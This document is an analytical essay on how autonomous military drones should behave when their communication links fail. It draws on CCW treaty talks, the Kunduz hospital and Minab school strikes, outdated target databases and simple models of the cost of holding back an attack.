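The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records reactions to it at the following week's preparatory meeting. The chair said the agreed elements included a requirement for control and human judgment. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to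 choose its own forms of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's wording on control should not be read to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. If other states accept that interpretation, the agreed wording does not by itself require a working communications link.

Support for going further was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29. The chair, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to conclude the talks by 2028.

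The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold favors a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates told others in the hallways. At about 02:00 on Saturday, November 21, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 03:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

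Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

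This forum is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty specific to autonomous weapons for at least two more years. The stricter view has to rest on the general law of attack, national policies such as Directive 3000.09, and any agreement a group of willing states might reach elsewhere.

### Shells and missiles cannot be recalled either

Supporters of autonomous weapons have a good argument that drones should be treated like other weapons that cannot be called off. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and many missiles cannot be redirected after launch. If children run into the target area while a shell is in the air, the gunner has not broken the law, provided the decision to fire was sound on the information reasonably available. The law requires feasible precautions, and after launch there may be none left to take.

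The obvious difference is that a shell might fly for one minute, while a vehicle might search for six hours, 360 times as long. To illustrate how this affects the risk, suppose one new protected site appears in the 30-square-kilometer valley every 72 hours on average, at a random time and place, and a strike endangers everything within 200 meters. Suppose also that each weapon leaves with a current no-strike list and receives no updates.

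| Weapon | Time from launch to strike | Chance that a new site has appeared anywhere in the valley | Chance that one has appeared within 200 meters of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 0.02% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cruise missile with a fixed target | 2 hours | 2.7% | About 1 in 8,600 |
| Searching vehicle | 6 hours | 8% | About 1 in 2,900 |

The vehicle's strike is about 360 times as likely as a shell's to endanger a site that appeared after launch, but only three times as likely as a cruise missile's. The missile is therefore a much better precedent for the vehicle than the shell is, and the law has never banned cruise missiles merely because nobody could recall them.

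Some of the disagreement is about which of the last two columns matters. If a commander has to vouch in advance for every strike the vehicle could make, as the ICRC argues, the relevant risk is the 8% chance that the assessment has become wrong somewhere in the valley. If only the strike that happens matters, the risk is 1 in 2,900, which a commander could reasonably accept for an important target. The true risk could be much higher for all three weapons, because real launchers hide near buildings and people fleeing a battle shelter in them.

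Another difference, besides time, is that the gunner and the missile planner know what they are aiming at, so staff can check that one place and delay the launch if something seems wrong. Nobody can do this for a target that the vehicle's software finds after the link has failed.

When the link fails, losing that check may matter more than losing the updates. If the recognition software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher in 1 of every 100 attacks, that error is about 29 times as likely as a new site near the strike, even in the sixth hour. A person watching the video might catch either problem.

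The comparison with shells therefore refutes the claim that every weapon must be recallable, but it is a much weaker justification for a weapon that searches for hours among civilians and picks its own target. A drone is almost equivalent to a shell if an operator chooses a parked launcher as its target and the link drops a minute before impact.

### What the decision to launch then requires

If nobody can cancel an attack after launch, its legality depends mostly on the decision to launch. Supporters of the missile comparison should accept this, since they rely on precautions people take before firing.

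Petraeus and Flanagan say that Ukrainian drone operators expect jamming. A commander who expects it can foresee at launch that the link will be lost and nobody will be able to stop the attack, and has to judge the whole flight on that basis.

The same applies to boundaries. A commander may have no idea that a clinic will open in a particular school, but if families are leaving the front every night, it is foreseeable that some building in the valley will take them in. The ICRC expects the risk of such changes to grow with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of events. One can turn the invented rate into a time limit. If changes come at random, once every *m* hours on average, the chance that at least one has occurred reaches *p* after

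*T* = −*m* × ln(1 − *p*)

With one change every 72 hours and an accepted chance of 1%, *T* is about 43 minutes. If the fighting speeds up and changes come every 12 hours, *T* falls to about 7 minutes. The law does not set a value for *p*, and commanders rarely have a good estimate of *m*, so the formula is more useful for comparing a quiet sector with a collapsing front than for setting an exact limit.

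Some changes are easier to prepare for because the commander's own side plans them. The advance at 00:40 was presumably in somebody's orders by Monday evening. Planners could have loaded the future control line with a start time, or programmed the aircraft to respect both the old line and the new one all night. They could have loaded the battery's move in the same way, as a closed zone that might turn out to be unnecessary. However, an enemy who recovers a crashed drone might find the next day's plan in its memory.

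Nobody on the staff could have added the clinic to the no-strike list in advance. But the commander could have excluded the villages from the attack area, or allowed attacks only on purpose-built launchers and not on trucks. The commander could also have sent a relay aircraft to maintain the link, launched several short flights with an updated list each time, or used the drone to search and left the strike to artillery. A lawyer would ask about these alternatives afterwards. If one of them was practical and would have put fewer civilians at risk, the commander would struggle to show that the precautions were adequate, even if nobody could have stopped the aircraft at 03:00.

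## Whether the delay lies in the link or in the database

By 02:40 in the hypothetical example, the clinic is on headquarters' no-strike list but not on the aircraft's copy. All three views of what a vehicle should do when out of contact rest on the assumption that this is the usual problem, in which somebody has the correct information and a fresh update would deliver it. Two real attacks on protected buildings test that assumption, though neither involved an uncrewed vehicle acting alone. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, a crewed gunship fired on a hospital. At Minab in Iran in 2026, cruise missiles hit a school after US officers had approved the site as a military target.

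### Kunduz, October 2015

US Special Forces were helping Afghan troops fight the Taliban in Kunduz when the Afghans asked for an airstrike on a Taliban-held building. A trauma center run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF, from its French name) was about 400 meters away. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF had given the center's correct coordinates to several US officials, and the no-strike database contained them.

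On October 3 an AC-130U gunship took off 69 minutes early for what its crew thought was an emergency. PBS reported that the US troops they meant to help were already on their way back. In the hurry, nobody loaded the no-strike list into the aircraft. A critical communications system failed on the way, so the crew could not exchange information with several headquarters, according to the investigation report quoted in *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the failure cut off video, email and electronic messages.

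The missing list did harm only because the crew fired at the wrong building. A missile threat from the ground had made them change course, and from their new position the targeting system pointed at an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched the description they had heard, and the hospital roughly did. It had no medical emblem they could readily see at night. The ground force commander and the controller guiding the strike also believed the crew had found the Taliban building.

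According to Campbell, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram about a minute before firing. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

The gunship opened fire at about 02:08. From about 02:19, MSF staff were telling US officials that the hospital was under attack. The warning went through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander stopped the strike at about 02:38. About 19 of the strike's 30 minutes came after the first warning, and most of that delay seems to have been on the ground, where people had to work out which aircraft was firing and at what.

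The investigators counted at least 30 deaths, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. The investigators identified 16 service members for possible discipline, and Campbell concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict. In his view the failures were not a war crime, because they were unintentional, but the charity considered them one and demanded an independent investigation.

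A restrictive default could have kept the gunship from firing, depending on what triggered it. Oktenli's list of conditions for an attack could include having the locations of protected sites aboard. The gunship had none, so under that condition its weapons would have stayed locked from takeoff, whatever happened to the radios. A rule triggered by a lost link might not have worked, because the crew lost their electronic messages but could still talk to the ground. Software that counted any working radio as contact would not have registered a lost link.

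It also matters who can restore the permission. The ground force commander would presumably have approved the attack, because he thought the crew had the right building. Only a comparison with the no-strike list, which the staff at Bagram had the means to make, could have exposed the error. Software is better suited to matching the two sets of coordinates than a duty officer is at two in the morning.

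The simplest remedy was to load the list before takeoff. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the military had begun to require this, according to the Press Herald. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest a rule that requires human confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital. With the list aboard, such a rule would have covered even the intended target.

Kunduz therefore supports the shared assumption. The entry was right, and a current copy in the cockpit would probably have saved the hospital.

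### Minab, February 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported a US military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the Tomahawk strike. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of the Times report, officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

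The death toll varies by source. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, a figure that included a fetus. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), US senators cited reports of at least 175 dead. The Airwars count is the most useful because the group checks official names against independent sources. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the number of munitions was still unknown.

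Much of what the public knows about the database entry comes from a CNN report of July 7, which Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* summarizes. The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the schoolyard. The military's record of the base next to the school was more than ten years old.

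The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Both figures could be right, since analysts can attach a newer picture to an older description. If so, the picture was taken after the fence went up, and new imagery alone would not have corrected the entry. Somebody would also have had to look at it and change the building's listed function.

According to the Los Angeles Times, whose reporting The Decoder also relays, one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. In a letter dated July 24, 2026, Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedure it has for reviewing a target after an analyst questions it, and why the school had stayed on the list for years.

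### Warnings that commanders could override

CNN's sources describe a system that could detect old entries. The military was using two databases: the Modernized Integrated Database, through which staff also distribute the no-strike list, and MARS, a newer system meant to replace it. Both displayed warnings that the information needed checking before use, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it could go onto a strike list.

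Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish. They put moving targets and immediate threats to US forces first, which left fixed sites such as the base for later. Senior commanders then approved targets despite the warnings. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Common Dreams, a US news site that also relayed the report.

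Several news organizations have reported that the intelligence was outdated, and the military's preliminary finding supports their reports. The claim that senior commanders knowingly bypassed warnings is weaker because it depends on CNN's anonymous sources. Central Command declined to comment on it, citing the investigation.

The role of AI is harder to establish. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts (recounted in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale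 Imagery*). Whatever part AI played at Minab, software that proposes targets faster does not update their records, and it gives analysts less time to check each one.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the findings in April. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

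A separate technical review had not begun by early July. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's CNN report of July 16, describes a damage assessment in three stages. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. If the sources are right, officers planning later strikes could not use the interviews to find other database entries that might have the same fault.

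### Two ages for one entry

A working link would not have protected the school. If the missiles were Block IV Tomahawks or later, controllers could have sent them a new target in flight, but they had no reason to because the official record still listed the site as a naval facility.

Short validity periods for permissions would not have helped either. If the missile had needed a renewal every ten minutes, headquarters would have compared the missile's copy with the official database, found that they matched and sent the renewal, even though the description in both was more than ten years old.

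Every stored entry has two ages. The age of the copy is the time since the vehicle's last confirmed update, and the age of the evidence is the time since somebody last established what the building was used for. A restrictive default based on time out of contact accounts only for the age of the copy.

| | Kunduz | Minab | The invented clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did headquarters have a correct entry? | Yes | No | Only from 02:40 |
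| What did the attacker have? | No list aboard | Coordinates from the outdated entry | The list from before 02:40 |
| Would a working data link have helped? | Probably | No | After 02:40 |
| Would a block on old target entries have helped? | No | Probably, if nobody could waive it | No |

Current information was also available at the school itself. A teacher quoted by Airwars was in the schoolyard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit at around 11:16. Someone watching live video of the site a few minutes earlier might have seen them. A drone with a camera and a working video link could therefore have given its operator a chance to catch an error in the database, but not if it had only a text link. Customary international law already supports such checks. As Human Rights Watch states the rule, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

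*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is fair with respect to data, since a drone attacking stored coordinates depends on them in the same way. But people approved the target at Minab, so the strike is weak evidence about how well software chooses targets on its own.

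### Putting a review date on each entry

Old evidence needs its own time limit. Analysts could give each target entry a review date, and targeting software could refuse to put the target on a strike list once that date had passed. If somebody last verified the building's use at time *v*, and the review interval for that type of site is *R*, an attack is allowed at time *t* only when

*t* ≤ *v* + *R*

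The databases that produced the Minab coordinates reportedly had a similar block, but a senior officer could approve the target anyway. A stronger rule would require new evidence to lift the block, such as a satellite image from the past 30 days and the name of the analyst who examined it. Seeing a rocket launcher fire at troops would be current evidence of its use, which would answer commanders' objection that emergencies leave no time to gather new evidence. The block would mostly affect buildings that nobody has looked at recently.

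Software must measure an entry's age from the date of its evidence, not the date of the last edit. If software had reset the date whenever someone opened the entry, the repeated reviews at Minab would have made it look current. Reviewers should have to record the building's current use and the image or report that supports it. A doubt like the one the analyst raised in 2019 should also suspend the entry until someone resolves it, which requires connecting the analysts' tools to the target database.

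When a target entry passes its review date, the site should become off limits. But a hospital should stay protected while staff check a no-strike entry that is overdue for review. Otherwise, a backlog would strip protection from hospitals because nobody had time to confirm that they were still open. The drawback is that some empty buildings would stay on the no-strike list.

How often entries should be reviewed depends on how often sites change. If 2% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, at random, the chance that an entry has become wrong after *a* years is 1 − e^(−0.02*a*). Of 1,000 such entries, about 181 would be wrong after ten years, about 20 after one year and about 5 after three months. A yearly review would remove most of the error, but it would still miss a school that had opened since the last review.

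### What the checking would cost

The work could be considerable. In a hypothetical region with 20,000 target entries, where a proper review of each entry takes two hours and an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing every entry once would take 25 analysts a full year.

| Review policy | Reviews a year | Hours a year | Full-time analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry once a year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 25 |
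| Every entry every three months | 80,000 | 160,000 | 100 |
| The 2,000 likeliest targets every three months, the rest every three years | 14,000 | 28,000 | About 18 |

The mixed policy takes less work than yearly reviews and keeps the entries for the most likely targets much more current. But the targets in a war may not be the ones on the list of likely targets. If planners suddenly needed 3,000 expired entries, 50 analysts working 12-hour days would take ten days to review them.

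If analysts instead spent 15 minutes comparing each entry with one recent image, the same team could check all 3,000 in a day and a quarter. This would miss many changes, since a clinic can look like an office from above. It might have been enough at Minab, because the fence had been visible for years and the December image showed children in the yard. Software could flag sites whose appearance had changed, so that analysts could examine those first.

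A block would also pressure the analysts who renew the dates. An analyst with 200 expired entries and an impatient commander could mark them all as confirmed without checking them. A second analyst could recheck a random sample, but rechecking 5% of the 14,000 reviews in the mixed policy would take another 1,400 hours a year, almost one more full-time post.

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-casualty specialists from ten to one full-time employee, according to CNN reporting relayed by Harici. These specialists do not maintain the target database, but the cuts left far fewer people to ask what else stood near a target. The move to MARS was years behind schedule, so official targeting data still depended on a 1980s system into which people type entries by hand.

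The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the Minab data, has also lost its director, General Jeffrey Kruse. Cohen reports that his departure came after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The public record does not show how many analysts the agency now assigns to old entries, so the effect of his departure on its database is uncertain.

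### Review dates aboard a vehicle

Technicians could also load each target's review date into the vehicle before launch. The vehicle could use this date, like a validity period, even with the link down. Storing it would add a few bytes to each entry.

It works only for targets that have an entry in the database. The hypothetical aircraft finds rocket launchers with its own sensors, and a launcher that arrived the same evening is in no database. The relevant date is then when analysts last searched the surrounding area for schools, clinics and other protected buildings. Planners could divide the valley into squares and allow attacks only in those that analysts had searched within, say, the past week. A square that nobody had searched, as could easily happen around small villages, would stay closed to attacks even if it contained few no-strike entries.

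## What holding back costs

In the four-hour example, planners set the aircraft's weapon permission to expire after 10 minutes and its permission to use the search area after 60. Both numbers were arbitrary. Shorter periods better protect a clinic that has just opened but let more rocket launchers escape, so planners need at least a rough estimate of the harm from striking a clinic and from letting a launcher escape.

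### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the limits that matter to a mission tighten at random, λ (lambda) times an hour on average. After *t* hours out of contact, the chance that at least one has tightened is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Let *V* be the value a force loses if the vehicle holds back, and *H* the expected harm if the vehicle acts after a change. Acting on the old limits has an expected cost of *H*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)). Holding back is better once this cost exceeds *V*, which happens after

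*t*\* = −(1/λ) × ln(1 − *V*/*H*)

If *V* is as large as *H* or larger, the vehicle should never hold back for this reason.

Suppose acting after a change would do 20 times as much harm as holding back, so *V*/*H* is 0.05. The threshold is then about 2.6 hours if there is one change every 50 hours, and about 15 minutes if there is one every 5 hours.

| *V*/*H* | One change every 50 hours | One change every 5 hours |
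|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 0.05 | 2.6 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.2 | 11 hours | 67 minutes |
| 0.5 | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

When *V*/*H* is small, the threshold is close to *V*/(λ*H*), so underestimating λ by a factor of ten makes the validity period ten times too long. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of λ, the rate of boundary changes, so it is the least well supported of the three inputs.

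*V* is what the force loses by waiting, which can be much less than the value of the target. If the launcher will still be there in an hour, or a mortar can hit it instead, *V* is small even if the commander badly wants the launcher destroyed.

*H* is an average over all changes, most of which happen far from the target. In the 30-square-kilometer valley, a new clinic at a random place has about a 0.4% chance of being within 200 meters of a given strike. If a commander considered hitting a clinic 1,000 times as bad as letting one launcher go, *H* would be only about four times *V*. With one new site every 72 hours, the threshold would be almost 20 hours. If families sheltered in the villages where launchers hide, making a new site ten times as likely to be near the strike, the threshold would fall to about 1.7 hours.

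Jules Hurst proposes a similar test in words, in an essay that the Modern War Institute reissued in a 2025 collection. He would let recognition software run unsupervised only if the probable harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can reduce the risk with control measures. A spam filter passes because its user can recover a lost email. A naval mine that has to distinguish warships from other vessels is much harder to justify. The model adds both kinds of loss together, even though a force may find an escaped launcher again the next day but cannot undo a strike on a clinic.

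### What the model leaves out

Changes cluster in time. Suppose one hour in ten is intense, with a change every 5 hours on average, and the others are quiet, with one every 200 hours. The campaign average is then about one change every 41 hours. If the enemy jams in 80% of the intense hours and 40% of the quiet ones, the average during jammed hours is about one change every 25 hours. For a *V*/*H* of 0.05, this lowers the threshold from 2.1 hours to about 1.3. Planners who used the campaign average would therefore set validity periods that are too long for the vehicles that lose their links. *V* may also be higher during jammed hours, because a launcher matters more during an enemy attack.

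Some changes to the map relax restrictions. For example, an aircraft that missed the reopening of the airspace over the old artillery position would only fly an unnecessary detour. Counting every amendment would therefore make λ too high.

Other dangers exist even if nothing has changed. The software can mistake a civilian truck for a launcher even with a perfect map. Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that if both sides' systems respond to each other at machine speed, they could escalate within minutes to an exchange that no commander intended. If the expected harm from these dangers is *E*, the vehicle should hold back once *E* + *H*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) exceeds *V*. If *E* alone exceeds *V*, the vehicle should not attack without a link even in the first minute.

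The calculation can't override legal duties. A commander can't justify an attack on a working clinic by entering a large enough *V*, and the duty to take feasible precautions applies even when the model's result supports attacking. The calculation is useful for choosing among lawful options, such as a validity period of 10 minutes or 30.

### What drones gain by finishing an attack

Most of the public evidence on *V* comes from Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into a target using video from the nose camera. Many now have *terminal guidance*, software that steers the drone the rest of the way to a target the operator has marked on the screen, even if the link fails.

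The best-known estimate is in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). It puts the success rate of strikes at 10% to 20% under manual control and 70% to 80% with onboard guidance. At the higher rate, a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

These estimates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance, not from a controlled trial. Skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time, so the software helps them much less than it helps novices. CSIS also uses a generous standard for a hit, under which the drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily its weakest part.

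Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with an FPV team in the Donbas and kept his own count of its sorties. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43% of the sorties hit their target, while enemy jamming brought down 31% and Ukrainian jammers that switched on without warning brought down about 3% more. Including missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%.

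His count allows a rough estimate of how many hits jamming prevented. Of the 69% of sorties that enemy jammers did not bring down, about 62% hit their targets. If guidance had saved every jammed drone, and those drones had then hit as often as the others, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, or 19 more hits per 100 sorties. To reach the 70% to 80% in the CSIS paper, the software would also have to prevent some pilot errors, which it probably does.

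But most of those hits would have added little. Most of the team's missions were against targets that another weapon had already struck, and Jajcay could not recall hitting anything beyond mortar range. An FPV sortie cost about $500 and took 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions. A mortar shell cost less than $100, and a good crew could land one in under five minutes. *V* is therefore close to zero for a target within mortar range.

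His figures are also getting old. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, and that the military was thought to want it on at least half of its 2025 purchases. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that by July 2026 terminal guidance was in wide use and had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described.

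The newer figures are better evidence of scale than of accuracy. All of the first ten test launches of one guidance module hit, according to a *Le Monde* account that RBC-Ukraine summarized in November 2025. A module with a true hit rate of 74% would hit ten times in a row about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with the CSIS range. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 200,000 verified drone strikes in June (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, 2026). That total doesn't give a hit rate without the number of launches, and a reusable bomber can strike several times in a night.

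This evidence supports letting a drone finish an attack that a person has started, but it has much less bearing on whether a drone should start one. The module in the ten-launch test takes over for the last 400 to 500 meters, which a drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers in about 30 seconds. Even if a boundary changed every 5 hours, the chance of a change during those 30 seconds would be about 1 in 600. CSIS gives an average lock distance of 1 kilometer in combat, which doubles the time to a minute.

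The restrictive default in the four-hour example lets the aircraft finish attacking a target that an operator has selected, so it would keep nearly all of the gain from terminal guidance. A stricter rule that made drones break off whenever the link dropped would lose that gain. It would also cancel attacks where nobody was jamming, because hills and buildings often cut the radio link as an FPV drone descends.

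One widely used Ukrainian system also separates movement from attack. When jamming disrupts the link, the operator of a drone with the VGI-9 module can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction. The drone flies through the jammed zone, and the operator looks for a target on the far side. CSIS says this feature alone significantly improves the odds of success, and using it does not require letting the drone attack without a link.

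The evidence is much thinner for drones that choose their own targets. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically did not handle the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target by themselves. On December 2, 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, as Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Public accounts of these weapons do not include how often they choose correctly. The value of letting them choose, which is the permission people argue about most, is also still unknown.

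### Robot teams that lose contact

Simulations of robot teams isolate one part of the cost, the time lost when robots cannot communicate. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), a change in the surroundings splits a team that must form a chain. A solution was possible in 48 of 100 random trials. Teams that had full contact from the start took 32.9 seconds on average. Robots that predicted what their missing teammates would do, and rejoined them while forming the chain, took 50.4 seconds. Robots that regained contact before starting the chain took 111.9 seconds.

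In the simulation, losing contact added about 50% to the time the robots needed when they kept working, and 240% when they stopped to find one another. This favors letting a vehicle continue the parts of its task that are still permitted while it tries to reconnect. However, the robots had no boundaries that could go out of date, so the simulation doesn't measure the risk of carrying on with outdated ones.

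A force can also try to avoid losing contact. *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization* (2026) tests a method for choosing robot teams that stay connected after an attack removes some members. The selected team met the connection requirement in all 3,619 simulated cases. In one example, 36 of the 56 possible ways to lose three robots would have split a team chosen without the requirement, and none would have split a team chosen with it. The requirement reduced performance when links were sparse, but not when they were plentiful. A jammed battlefield is closer to the sparse case, and a jammer can cut many links at once without destroying any robots.

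Permanent contact also restricts where robots can go. *Path Planning Optimisation for SParse, AwaRe and Cooperative Networked Aerial Robot Teams* (2026) argues that intermittent contact frees them to move and can improve the mission. In *CoCoPlan* (2026), the robots agree on a time and on positions from which they can all communicate, then share data and replan when they get there.

Scheduled meetings would limit how long a military vehicle is out of contact. Suppose each meeting requires a 12-minute detour. If the limit is 2.6 hours, the detours take up about 8% of the flight. If it is 15 minutes, they take up 80%. Meetings are therefore practical in a quiet sector, but near a moving front a relay aircraft or a cable would probably be better.

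### Can an enemy jam its way to safety?

A restrictive default might let an enemy protect an area by jamming it. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli replies that the enemy is attacking links and sensors anyway, and that keeping full permissions when the evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

If a drone must break off its attack when it loses its link, how much safety the enemy gains depends mainly on the reach of the jammer. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that work out to 200 or 300 meters, according to CSIS. An operator who marks the target from a kilometer away still has a link at that moment, and the drone crosses the last 300 meters in 18 seconds. If the drone may finish the attack without a link, a jammer with such a short reach doesn't protect the equipment.

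Long-range jamming is a more serious problem because the drone's operator may never see the target. If a rule blocks new attacks as soon as the link drops, the drone can't start an attack inside the jammed area. If permission instead expires ten minutes after the last update, a drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour can attack up to 10 kilometers inside. The jammer's operator would then have to cover a much deeper area to get the same protection, but people in the outer 10 kilometers would be exposed to attacks based on limits up to ten minutes old.

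The protection also has gaps. Jajcay found that enemy jamming grounded the enemy's own drones too. In 2023, most FPV control links used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 the links ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Russian and Ukrainian jammers along the front could not cover them all, as Oleksandra Molloy found in interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and officials (Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*). One interviewee said that units often send a single drone to find and destroy the jammer before the others follow.

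Fiber-optic drones avoid the problem because their link runs through a thin cable that unwinds in flight. By September 2026, they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). Their typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometers, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50. An operator connected by cable can receive the latest no-strike list and call off an attack at any moment before impact. This weakens the case for letting radio-controlled drones choose targets alone, at least within cable range. But the cable snags on trees, and a drone that circles or doubles back can tangle it, so these drones suit a direct attack much better than a six-hour search.

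A force loses less by holding back when a disarmed vehicle can still do useful work, such as tracking targets and relaying messages. If the vehicle keeps 60% of its value when disarmed, *V*/*H* falls from 0.05 to 0.02. With one change every 50 hours, the threshold for disarming it then drops from 2.6 hours to about 1, so the force can disarm it earlier.

Both sides in Ukraine already divide the work in this way. Russian forces use one drone to watch a Ukrainian gun and a separate Lancet loitering munition to attack it, while the first drone stays overhead to see the result. Units also fly drones as radio relays when jamming disrupts links on the ground. But a vehicle can relay messages only if someone can receive them. Deep inside a jammed area, it may have to fly back to deliver its report, as in Corbett's proposal, and a launcher can drive away in the meantime. Wide-area jamming would therefore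 still give the enemy's moving targets some protection.

### Costs for four kinds of task

| Task | What the force loses if the vehicle holds back | How quickly old limits become dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Nothing if it only gives up attacks, but a great deal if it has to leave | Slowly, since only airspace changes matter |
| Strike on a fixed target | Usually time, plus the drones spent on getting one through | Slowly, if staff checked the site recently |
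| Search for moving targets | Often the whole opportunity | Quickly, because the strike could be anywhere in the area |
| Defense against incoming attack | Whatever the missed weapon destroys | Quickly, if friendly aircraft share the airspace |

An unarmed reconnaissance drone has no attack permission to withdraw, so the only decision is whether it should leave its search area. Molloy cites an estimate that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. A rule that sent reconnaissance drones home whenever jamming started would deprive commanders of much of that data. It makes more sense to let the drones keep searching and bar them only from places where a new airspace limit is likely, such as the blocks of airspace above known artillery positions.

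For a fixed target, *V* stays low because staff can check one site before launch and the target will usually still be there tomorrow. The difficulty of getting a weapon through raises *V*. Only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets, according to a study by the British research institute RUSI that Militarnyi summarized in *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. If one drone gets through and then aborts because its link is down, the force has to launch about ten more to replace it.

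Ukraine's armed forces also gave the RUSI researchers data on GMLRS, a satellite-guided rocket. Its hit rate fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Jamming and interception were both important causes, so the decline does not measure the effect of lost links alone. The balance between jamming and guidance can also shift quickly. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

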